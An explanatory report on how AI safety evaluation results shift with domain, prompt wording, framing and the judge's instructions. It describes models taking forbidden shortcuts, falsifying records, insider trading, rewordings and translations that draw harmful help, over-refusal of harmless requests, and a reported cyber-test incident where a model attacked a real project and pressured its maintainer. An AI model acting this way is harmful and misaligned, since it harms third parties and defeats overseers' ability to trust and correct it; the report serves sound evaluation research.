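# Do AI safety test results hold across domains, prompt wordings and cases with no clear safe choice?

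## What is a vulnerability profile, and what counts as a change of wording?

A safety evaluation tests how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behaves when it has the chance to do something harmful or forbidden. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers run these tests. The result is usually the percentage of runs in which the model did the unsafe thing. People who rely on that percentage often want to apply it to situations the test didn't cover. A hospital that plans to use a model cares about medical advice, for example, but the test may have dealt with computer security, and hospital staff won't phrase their requests the way the test did. Whether the result holds for the hospital depends on which part of the result is supposed to hold and on what the new wording changes.

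### What a safety evaluation measures

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as an input for an AI system and logic for grading the output. The input can be a single question, but increasingly it is a simulated workplace where the model reads files, calls software tools and works through many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also describes this shift. Models produce their output partly by chance, so testers repeat each case because the same input can lead to a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next. A judge, which may be a person, a second language model or a fixed rule in code, labels each run as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the share of runs labeled unsafe.

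Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven simulated workplaces. In one of them, the model has to keep cloud services running through a budget shortfall. The official procedure is to scale the services down, request an extension and record the decision. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Code labels each run by inspecting the final state of the simulated system, so the label doesn't depend on how the model explains itself. Ten models ran eight versions of each of the seven tasks, three times per version, and took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two of the ten models produced about two thirds of those cases, and three of the seven tasks produced 85% of them, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave in a particular task.

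That figure measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than capability, which is what it is able to do. The two are easy to confuse because a low failure rate could mean either that the model is disposed to behave well or that it is not competent enough to misbehave.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to rule out incompetence as an explanation for unsafe choices. They gave each model two tools and instructions saying that either could complete the task. One tool was safe, and the instructions explicitly warned against using the other. The forbidden tool needed no input, so using it took no skill. The safe tool returned an error every time the model called it, while increasingly forceful messages urged the model to finish. The model's next choice depends far more on its inclination than on its ability.

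Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, checked that their models could do the job properly. In one task, seven models filled in records such as tax forms from a fixed set of facts. Under the normal filing rule, 94.5% of runs ended in a faithful record. When the prompt replaced that rule with an internal one that pointed to a figure at odds with the facts, the average rate of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. Inability can't explain this rise, since the models could complete the records faithfully under the normal rule. Qi and colleagues conclude that a failure rate describes a model under a particular condition, and that anyone who reports the rate should also report the condition. Similarly, in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) kept only a narrower claim when a paper left out the conditions of a test.

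Capability and propensity also differ in mathematical shape. More capability generally helps, so standard test theory draws the chance of success as a curve that only rises with ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little, and they model success as a hill:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

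Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the acceptable band, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The number a sets how steeply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the curve's peak to 1. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance of $30 is worth most on average, but a very cautious model wrongly takes the $10 and a reckless one wrongly gambles on the $500. In safety testing, the overcautious error is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request. A test that counts only harmful compliance would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

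Methods for measuring propensity are still new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that suggest taking propensities into account. But OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outside evaluators should test claims about propensity, though it covers tests of capabilities and safeguards in some detail.

### Vulnerability profiles and three senses of "it generalises"

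Well-behaved models rarely fail in a neutral setting, so testers often add a stressor, a feature of the situation that makes unsafe behaviour more likely. Examples include time pressure and an order from someone senior. A vulnerability profile is the pattern of a model's failure rates across stressors, or across kinds of request, within one domain. A domain is the subject area or setting of the test, such as cybersecurity or securities trading.

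Suppose that two invented models, X and Y, face the same three stressors in two domains, with these failure rates in percent:

| | Time pressure | Authority | Money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, domain A | 10 | 40 | 20 | 23.3 |
| Model X, domain B | 20 | 70 | 35 | 41.7 |
| Model Y, domain A | 5 | 15 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Model Y, domain B | 30 | 15 | 5 | 16.7 |

If someone tests only in domain A and says the result "generalises" to B, they could mean that the failure rate is about the same in B. This is exactly right for Y's average rate but badly wrong for X's, which nearly doubles. They could also mean that the models rank in the same order, which is true, since X has the higher average in both domains. Or they could mean that the same stressors do the most damage. X's stressors keep the same order in both domains, with authority worst, then money, then time pressure, though its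 failure rates are higher in B. Y's order reverses, so an engineer who used the results from A to protect Y against offers of money would be guarding against its smallest weakness in B.

The ranking also depends on the stressor. X is worse than Y on average in both domains, but under time pressure alone Y is worse in B, and under money the order flips in the opposite direction. The average ranking can therefore stay the same across domains even when the ranking changes for the one stressor that a particular user will meet.

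Psychologists met the same ambiguity when they asked whether personality is stable. *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits* distinguishes several types of change, including change in a group's average level, in the ranking of people within the group and in a single person's profile. *Stick to your role!* applies the last two to language models, but examines stability across contexts instead of across years. It illustrates stability of ranking with the question of whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and stability of profile with the question of whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence.

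The choice of statistic matters too. One common way to measure the distance between two profiles is to square the differences and add them up. For X this gives 10² + 30² + 15² = 1,225, and for Y it gives 25² + 0² + 25² = 1,250. By that measure the two models changed by almost the same amount, although X kept its pattern and Y reversed it. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* takes a remedy from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who separate a profile's elevation (its average), scatter (how widely the scores vary) and shape (which scores are high and which low). Subtracting each profile's average first reduces the distance for X to about 217 but leaves Y's at 1,250. Most of what remains for X is extra scatter, and removing that as well brings the distance close to zero.

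*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is probably the closest real counterpart to a vulnerability profile. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation, such as a threat to replace the model, across 11 simulated environments and 23 models, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. They prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a far bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. When they pool environments, each model gets its own baseline in each environment, but each feature has one effect throughout. That suits a model like X but would mislead for Y, whose rates averaged over the two domains are 17.5, 15 and 17.5%, which makes the three stressors look almost the same. Because a pooled effect assumes that the pattern carries over, it can't be evidence that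 it does.

Real models can resemble either of the invented ones. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models from most cautious to most risk-taking on three tasks. Five kept the same order relative to each other on all three. The sixth, Grok 4, was the biggest risk-taker on one task and the most cautious on the other two. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) compared four models in five domains. One model inspected safety evidence most often in every domain and another least often, while the order of the middle two changed. Although this ranking was fairly steady, each model's rate varied by 10 to 16 points between domains.

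### Wording, framing and the task itself

A benchmark, which is a published set of test items, normally presents and scores each item in a single wording, its canonical prompt. There are several ways to depart from it, and they don't test the same thing. A harmless question about computers shows the difference:

| Kind of change | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None (canonical prompt) | How do I kill a process that has frozen on my Linux laptop? |
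| Wording variant | A process on my Linux laptop has frozen. How can I kill it? |
| Framing change | I'm due on stage in five minutes. How do I kill a process that has frozen on my Linux laptop? |
| Change to the task | How do I kill a process that a colleague is running on our shared Linux server? |

A wording variant keeps the request, the facts and the stakes the same. A framing change keeps the request but adds a social or contextual cue, in this case urgency. Recasting a harmful request as an engineering problem is also a framing change, and *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) links it to higher compliance. A task change alters what the user wants, or what is possible or permitted. Here, the colleague may need that process, so a careful answer now has to raise the question of permission.

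Many stressors are framing changes, and a vulnerability profile is largely a record of how a model responds to them. Wording variants, however, should make no difference, and if they do, the profile is in doubt. Suppose Model X fails 10% of the time under time pressure in domain A and 20% under financial pressure. If rephrasing the sentence about the deadline raised the first figure to 25%, the order of the two stressors would depend on how the prompt happened to be worded. A good design therefore varies wording and framing separately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) does this with dilemmas that offer a tempting shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. It crosses five levels of pressure with two framings, one of which tells the model to assume it has human-like impulses, and runs three paraphrases of each dilemma. Readers can then compare the effect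 of a shutdown threat with the effect of a paraphrase.

Testers also need to examine each change to the task separately. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. A tester who made both changes at once and attributed the result to "pressure" would have misidentified the main cause.

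People disagree about what counts as a change of wording, though, and a tool's name is a good example. Sehwag and colleagues renamed a forbidden tool from force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access to enable_direct_log_access_mode. Across such renamings, OpenAI's o4-mini went from choosing the forbidden tool 15.8% of the time to 59.3%, although the tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same. Sehwag and colleagues infer that the model had reacted more to alarming words than to consequences, which treats the name as wording. But a name can also be seen as a fact about the situation. An employee who finds a switch labelled "enable direct log access mode" might reasonably suppose that the company means staff to use it. The first reading seems stronger in this case because the explicit warning was still there, but it is hard to argue that the new name carried no information.

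Changing a tool's description can alter a task more than changing its name. In a cybersecurity task that Qi and colleagues ran, the tool list described the risky tool as one applied under an authorised change request, and three of the seven models mostly used it without first trying the normal tool. That description bears on permission, so it is hard to call it mere wording. Adding urgency can also change the task, because a real emergency sometimes justifies skipping a check. A workable test is that the task has changed if an informed person who read both versions would judge the same action differently in each.

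### Clear-cut and ambiguous domains

That test depends on informed people agreeing on a verdict. In a clear-cut domain, they do. If the ledger shows an income of $100,000 and the model enters $60,000 in the field for verified income, the record is false, and a few lines of code can show this. A domain is ambiguous if its test cases have no agreed safe choice because facts are missing, rules conflict or values differ. Anthropic gives an example in its announcement of grants for research on users' wellbeing. A diet and workout plan is a reasonable answer to someone who asks about losing weight, but it could harm that person if they have a history of disordered eating. When the model has no information about that history, competent clinicians could disagree about how much it should ask before it answers.

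Test builders have good reasons to prefer the first sort of case. When a model enters the wrong income, nobody can blame the judge's opinions for the failure, and two laboratories that run the same test will count the same failures. Anthropic's guide to evaluations says that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a good task, and that a task needs more work if they wouldn't. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* likewise lists ambiguous items as a flaw, even though many questions about wellbeing are ambiguous. Sehwag and colleagues chose their domains partly for their clear ethical boundaries.

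The label applies to a set of test cases more than to a subject. Medicine includes cases with a clear safe choice and cases without one, and a single fact can turn one kind into the other. If someone who wants to lose weight has already mentioned treatment for an eating disorder, most clinicians would agree that the standard diet plan is the wrong answer, and a test builder could then include the case.

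## How much do safety results change when only the wording changes?

Researchers first measured the effect of wording on capability tests, where each question has a right answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only a prompt's layout, such as its capitalisation, its spacing or the punctuation after a heading. On each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random layouts and measured the gap between the model's highest and lowest accuracy. For Meta's Llama-2-13B, the gap was as large as 76 percentage points, but the median was 7.5. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or the larger Llama-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

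Wording changes still affect newer models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray quotation marks, personas and paraphrases to eight widely used benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by up to about 21%, and a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63% of cases. Paraphrase was usually the mildest change. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and the open-weight models' scores by at most 1.2, while the most damaging typo or spacing change lowered every model's score by at least 6.5. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrase, though it ran with minimal reasoning. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions clearer and so easier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5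 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger models.

To separate hard questions from awkward wordings, Romanou and colleagues split up the variance in a model's results. Let Y be 1 when the model answers an item correctly under some wording and 0 when it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

where V_item is the variance between the items' average scores and V_prompt is the average variance within an item as its wording changes. If a model always gets one question right and gets a second one right under half of its wordings, the total variance is 0.1875. Wording accounts for 0.125 of that, or two thirds. For most of the open-weight models the share was about half, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 it was more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and so the effect of a new wording can't be told apart from the effect of asking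 again.

A safety test's average score could barely change when prompts are reworded, even if the model now complies with some harmful requests it used to refuse, because it may also refuse others it used to comply with. Such offsetting changes arguably matter little on a capability test, but on a safety test, refusing one harmful request doesn't make up for complying with another.

### The same harmful requests in five forms

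Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran the most careful test of this on ordinary chat requests. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. Each request appeared in five forms:

- the original English, which is the canonical prompt
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again
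- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of the two languages, with Chinese noun phrases inside an English sentence
- an indirect version, which recast the request as an indirect or hypothetical question.

The researchers prepared every version in advance and sent identical text to five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. This avoids a flaw in some earlier work, where the model under test did the rewriting, so the results depended on its rewriting skill as well as its safety. A Claude model then judged whether each response gave usable harmful help.

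The failure rate, averaged over the five models, stayed between about 8% and 13% for every form. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewritten form with the original for each model. Only six of these 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and five of the six were reductions. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini, whose failure rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% in Chinese. No form had the highest failure rate for every model. The comparisons had limited statistical power, so some modest effects probably went undetected.

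The results for individual requests look quite different (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Failure rate, canonical | Range across the five forms | Unsafe in at least one form | Safe in canonical, unsafe in another | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3–13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 4.3–7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 10.8–15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
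| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 6.5–14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 6.8–20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most striking example of how averages can hide the effect of wording. It gave unsafe help on 55 of the 370 requests in their canonical wording, and no other form had a higher count. But another 48 requests that it handled safely in the canonical wording drew unsafe help in at least one other form, bringing the total to 103.

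The total counts a request as unsafe if it fails in any form, so it can never be lower than the failure rate for the worst single form and will almost always be higher. If a model failed each request 10% of the time purely by chance, whatever the wording, one pass through the benchmark would give a failure rate of 10%, but five passes would give a total of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between the total and the worst single form has a confidence interval above zero for all five models. On its own, this is weak evidence that wording matters, because the gap can't be negative.

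The finding therefore depends on how often safety results change when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers ran each canonical prompt five times with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and none of the 370 requests turned from safe to unsafe for either model. DeepSeek-V3's responses differed in wording on 98% of repeats, but the safety label never changed. The 9.2% and 6.2% of requests that became unsafe in a new form therefore look like a real effect of the form rather than random variation.

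This is good evidence for those two models, but it doesn't extend to the headline numbers. Zhou and colleagues measured no floor for the Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has by far the biggest gap. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero. Most people use models at higher temperatures, where chance would cause more failures. The floor also doesn't rule out the possibility that the judge makes different mistakes in different languages, although a human annotator agreed with it fairly well in both English and Chinese.

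A second worry is that some rewrites changed the request. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect ones did. The indirect form changes the framing even when it keeps the intent, and it sometimes softened a demand for instructions into an abstract question, which may explain part of DeepSeek-V3's drop from 18.9% to 6.8% in that form. However, counting only the rewrites that kept the intent barely changed the union. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

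Three of the four rewrites also relied on the same Chinese translation software, so the five forms are a narrow sample of the ways people might phrase a request. On average, testing one form caught 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and testing three caught 85%. Those figures apply only to this set of forms, so three wordings may not be enough elsewhere.

As a control, the researchers applied the same rewording to 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that can look alarming. Models answered between 6% and 18% of these requests in their original form but refused them in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 switched to refusing harmless requests more often than they switched to complying with harmful ones. The harmful and harmless sets cover different topics, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes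 a model's decisions less predictable in both directions rather than specifically weakening its safety.

### One scenario in many versions

A benchmark of 370 requests shows how many items change result between forms, but it has only one response per item and form, so it can't show how much the failure rate on a single item changes. An experiment on insider trading can show this, but only for one scenario. Researchers took a published scenario in which the model works as a trading agent for a firm close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and mentions that management would disapprove of trading on it. The researchers wrote 36 alternative versions that kept this dilemma but changed the characters' names, the punctuation, the sentence structure or the whole text. They ran each of seven models 300 times on every version.

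For Llama-3.3-70B, the name of the firm alone had a large effect:

| Name of the firm | Runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs per version, chance would typically move such a rate by about three points, so it can't explain a 45-point swing. Six repeat batches of the original scenario also varied far less than the rewrites did. Llama's swing across all the versions was 88.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-235B were also highly unstable. Changes to sentences and wording generally had more effect than changes to names.

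Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B never traded on the tip in any version. This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from one fairly blatant scenario, which may be too clear-cut for wording to change what these models do.

The rewrites arguably changed more than the wording, but an informed person would judge the trade to be illegal in every version. Some full rewrites slightly changed a number, such as the loss on a stock from 7% to 8%, and a company's name might carry associations. Neither difference is a reason to break the law more often. The more serious limit is that this is one scenario. The four unstable models also broke the law more often in the published version than on average across the rewrites, which raises the separate question of whether they had been trained on the scenario.

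### Requests to models that can act

A model's words don't fully predict its actions. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) tested this in Korean, a language that marks politeness and social rank in its grammar. The study has 52 task families, each with a harmful request and a related harmless one. It added fixed opening phrases to neutral requests to make them polite, indirect, authoritative or urgent, or to have the user promise to take responsibility. Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 received the requests three times each, first as plain chat and then with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files, sending data and posting notices.

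Without tools, no response to any wording counted as unsafe. With tools, the models broke the simulated system's safety rules in some runs, at a rate that depended on the wording. Urgent wording led to the highest rate for all three models. In one later run, Qwen3-8B wrote that it couldn't carry out the request, but it had already opened a restricted file without the required approval.

The contrast between harmless words and harmful actions is important if it holds, but the zero for text may be too low. Kim scored the text with fixed rules that matched expressions of refusal or compliance. When Zhou and colleagues tried a simple phrase detector on their own data, it labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the cases their main judge had found. The rates for tool use are more reliable because they depend on what the model did to the simulated system.

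The effect of urgency is less certain than the first set of numbers suggests. The original urgent phrase told the model to act at once and leave the procedural checks until later. That is more than a change of tone, since it appears to give permission to skip a safeguard. Kim therefore wrote a milder version that mentioned the shortage of time but asked the model to keep to the necessary procedures, and compared it with a neutral phrase of similar length. The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation:

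| Model | Neutral | Urgent | Milder urgency | Neutral phrase of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 15.4 | 8.3 | 6.4 |

The milder urgent phrase still produced a higher rate for every model, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For the two smaller models, results differed between the two phrases on only three of the 52 tasks, and even when all three differ in the same direction, the test Kim used can't give a p-value below 0.25. With Qwen3-32B, identical prompts produced rates of 5.8%, 11.5% and 7.7% on three successive runs, so the rate varied more between runs than the 1.9 points separating the two phrases. In the main experiment, the models could also see a label naming the form of each harmful request, so some of the apparent effect of urgent wording may have come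 from labelling the request as urgent.

Varying the form did turn up failures in new tasks. Qwen3-32B failed on 12 of the 52 harmful tasks under an appeal to authority, and the other three phrases in the follow-up experiment brought the total to 21. This total is another union, counting every task that failed under at least one phrase, and it lacks the noise floor that supports Zhou and colleagues' result. Kim ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so nine more runs per task would have found some extra failures even with the same phrase. Kim acknowledges that a comparison with equal numbers of runs still needs to be done.

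The largest change in the study was in how often Qwen3-8B completed harmless tasks, which rose from 11.5% when the request was neutral to 94.2% when the user promised to take responsibility. Qwen3-32B was the best of the three models on neutral requests, but Qwen3-8B was the best on average over all six forms of the request. Inactivity can't fully explain Qwen3-8B's low failure rates, because when the user promised to take responsibility, the model completed nearly all of the harmless tasks and broke a rule in only 0.6% of the harmful runs.

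### Weaker effects, and effects of what the user asks for

A five-day project by a small team found mixed evidence that wording affects safety results. The team gave 14 models three tests, which covered honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They rewrote the prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to changes of mood and framing. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' results changed more when the prompt was reworded than when the original was repeated. This pattern was less clear on the other two tests. The team expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but the data supported neither idea.

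The most consistent result was that hypothetical framing increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few older Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. Hypothetical framing also changes more than the wording.

The project used too few prompts and runs to show that wording has little effect. Each test had only two or three original prompts, and each rewrite was run four times. On the tests of honesty and persuasion, that makes eight runs per model and type of rewrite, so one different response moves the rate by 12.5 points. With that much noise, effects of the size that Zhou and colleagues found would not be detectable. Many of the scores were also close to 0% or 100%, which left little room to move in one direction. The project does show that a handful of prompts isn't enough to establish a general rule about which changes matter.

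Heverin (2026) used a larger set of prompts in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*. He tried 25 variations of each of about 65 requests for malicious material that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused. The variations gave the model a role, made the request hypothetical, changed its scale, added restrictions or asked for something more abstract. Both models refused more than 94% of the time, but GPT-4o gave at least partial help with one or more variations of 28% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 32%.

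The type of variation made only a small difference. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was below 0.09 for both models. The kind of output requested mattered far more. Of the variations asking for the text of a ransom message, 16% succeeded with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while none of those asking for working malware code succeeded with either model.

The failures were also concentrated in a minority of the original requests, which failed repeatedly. GPT-4o's overall failure rate was 4.4%. If every variation had been equally likely to fail, about two thirds of the requests would have failed at least once in 25 tries, but only 28% did. This fits with the idea that wording changes the outcome only for some kinds of request, those close to the edge of what a model will refuse.

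Heverin's study has two weaknesses as a test of wording. First, all the original requests had been refused, so rewording could only make the results worse, and he didn't repeat those requests unchanged to see how many would have been answered anyway. Second, several variations changed the request itself. Asking for a general description instead of finished code is asking for less, so a partial answer may be reasonable. If these variations had changed only the wording, the effect might have been even smaller.

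### What happened when the facts changed

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the frontier. The best recent evidence on stronger models comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

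In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed that run in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and edited this summary to say or suggest that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 steps with simulated tools. In separate conversations, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

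With about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The attack rate fell to 3 out of 25 runs only when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack.

These edits changed the facts and the stakes, not just the wording, and a responsible person would have stopped. The replay showed the opposite problem from the insider-trading experiment, where a firm's name made a large difference and shouldn't have made any. A failure rate that stays the same across versions of a prompt is sometimes a bad sign, and a test that measured only stability would have given Mythos 5 a perfect score on the replay.

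Which models appeared to act against their own judgement depended partly on how the researchers phrased one question. Mythos 5 judged the attack correctly when asked about it directly, but acted against that judgement during the task. Five of the other six models in the comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked frequently in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

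Järviniemi and colleagues note that instructions about a task's limits would normally come from the user or the system's operator, not the model's own summary, so the same facts might have more effect if the user or operator stated them. They also ran 100 other simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. Some of that difference may be due to how readily each model identifies a scenario as a possible test.

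### Why averages and single cases disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between these results comes from what the researchers averaged over. When a benchmark moves from one wording to another, the change in its failure rate is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{newly unsafe}} - n_{\text{newly safe}}}{n}$$

where n is the number of requests. Flips in opposite directions cancel. Zhou and colleagues' figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro show this at work in the indirect form. About 17 requests became unsafe and about 45 became safe, so the failure rate fell by 7.6 points. On the average this form looks protective, but it also opened up 17 harmful requests that the canonical prompts had marked as safe. Altogether, 62 of the 370 requests changed sides.

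When a test uses only one scenario, the effects of wording can't cancel out across scenarios. If that scenario is near the model's tipping point, a new name can move the rate by 45 points, but if it is far from it, 36 rewrites may do nothing. The tipping point depends on the model and on what the user wants, which would explain why Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5 behaved so differently in the same scenario and why results for Heverin's requests for ransom messages were so much less stable than those for his requests for code. This explanation is still a conjecture. No one has yet tested it with hundreds of items, many wordings of each and enough repeats to estimate a separate failure rate for every combination.

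For now, one wording is probably enough to estimate a model's average failure rate on a large and varied benchmark to within several points, but it's a poor basis for saying that a particular request is safe. Vulnerability profiles fall between these two cases. Each entry often rests on a few elaborate scenarios, because simulated workplaces take a lot of work to build, and with so few scenarios, the results that flip when the wording changes may not cancel out.

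## How much of the change comes from the grader, from chance or from the model recognising the test?

A model can seem sensitive to wording because its failure rate changes between two versions of a prompt, even if it is equally inclined to do harm under both. The judge may label similar responses differently, the model may respond differently by chance on a second run, or the new wording may make the situation look more or less like a test.

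The judge's part is the easiest to write down. Suppose a model gives unsafe help in a share f of its responses. The judge catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share a of the safe ones. The measured failure rate is then

$$m = s f + a(1 - f)$$

If f is 20%, s is 90% and a is zero, the measured rate is 18%. Suppose a reworded prompt makes the model give the same harmful help in a different style, and the judge catches only 66% of it. The measured rate falls to 13.2%, although the model is as harmful as before. A 24-point drop in the share a judge catches is realistic. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in output style raised the share of harmful responses that judges missed by up to 24 percentage points.

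### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

Zhang's own experiment varied the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used public benchmark. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same responses under 12 prompts, so any change in the failure rate had to come from the judge.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, usable information that would help someone do what the request described. Half told the judge to check each claim in a response separately, and half told it to assess the response as a whole. Within each half, three prompts gave the judge an expert persona and three didn't. That makes four types of prompt, each in three versions that differed only in wording. The table shows the results, with rates in percent and swings in percentage points (small mismatches are due to rounding):

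| Model that gave the responses | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Swing, all 12 prompts | Largest swing from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

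Rewording the judge's prompt changed the failure rate more than switching to a different type of prompt. Assessing responses as a whole instead of claim by claim raised the average failure rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and dropping the judge's persona raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. But DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% when the prompt called the judge an expert in AI safety assessment and 33.3% when it called the judge a seasoned content safety specialist. Zhang suggests that such phrases make the judge more or less strict. The job title can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3's rate was also 20.3% under one prompt without a persona and 37.5% under another, although both asked in one line for an assessment based on a rubric.

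The ranking of the models was steadier than their scores. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.89 across pairs of prompts. With six models, that means switching from one prompt to another typically reversed the order of about one pair of models out of 15. DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate under every prompt.

The order of models with similar scores did change between prompts. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts put a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6% of the resamples for GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6. These percentages make the rankings look less stable than they are, because a resample counts as a reversal even if only one of the 12 prompts gives a different order. On the full set of requests, GLM-5 had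 a higher failure rate than Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, a lower rate under two and the same rate under one.

The effect also depended heavily on the subject of the request:

| Category | Requests | Average failure rate (%) | Swing across the 12 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
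| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0 | 3.5 |
| Other illegal activity | 65 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

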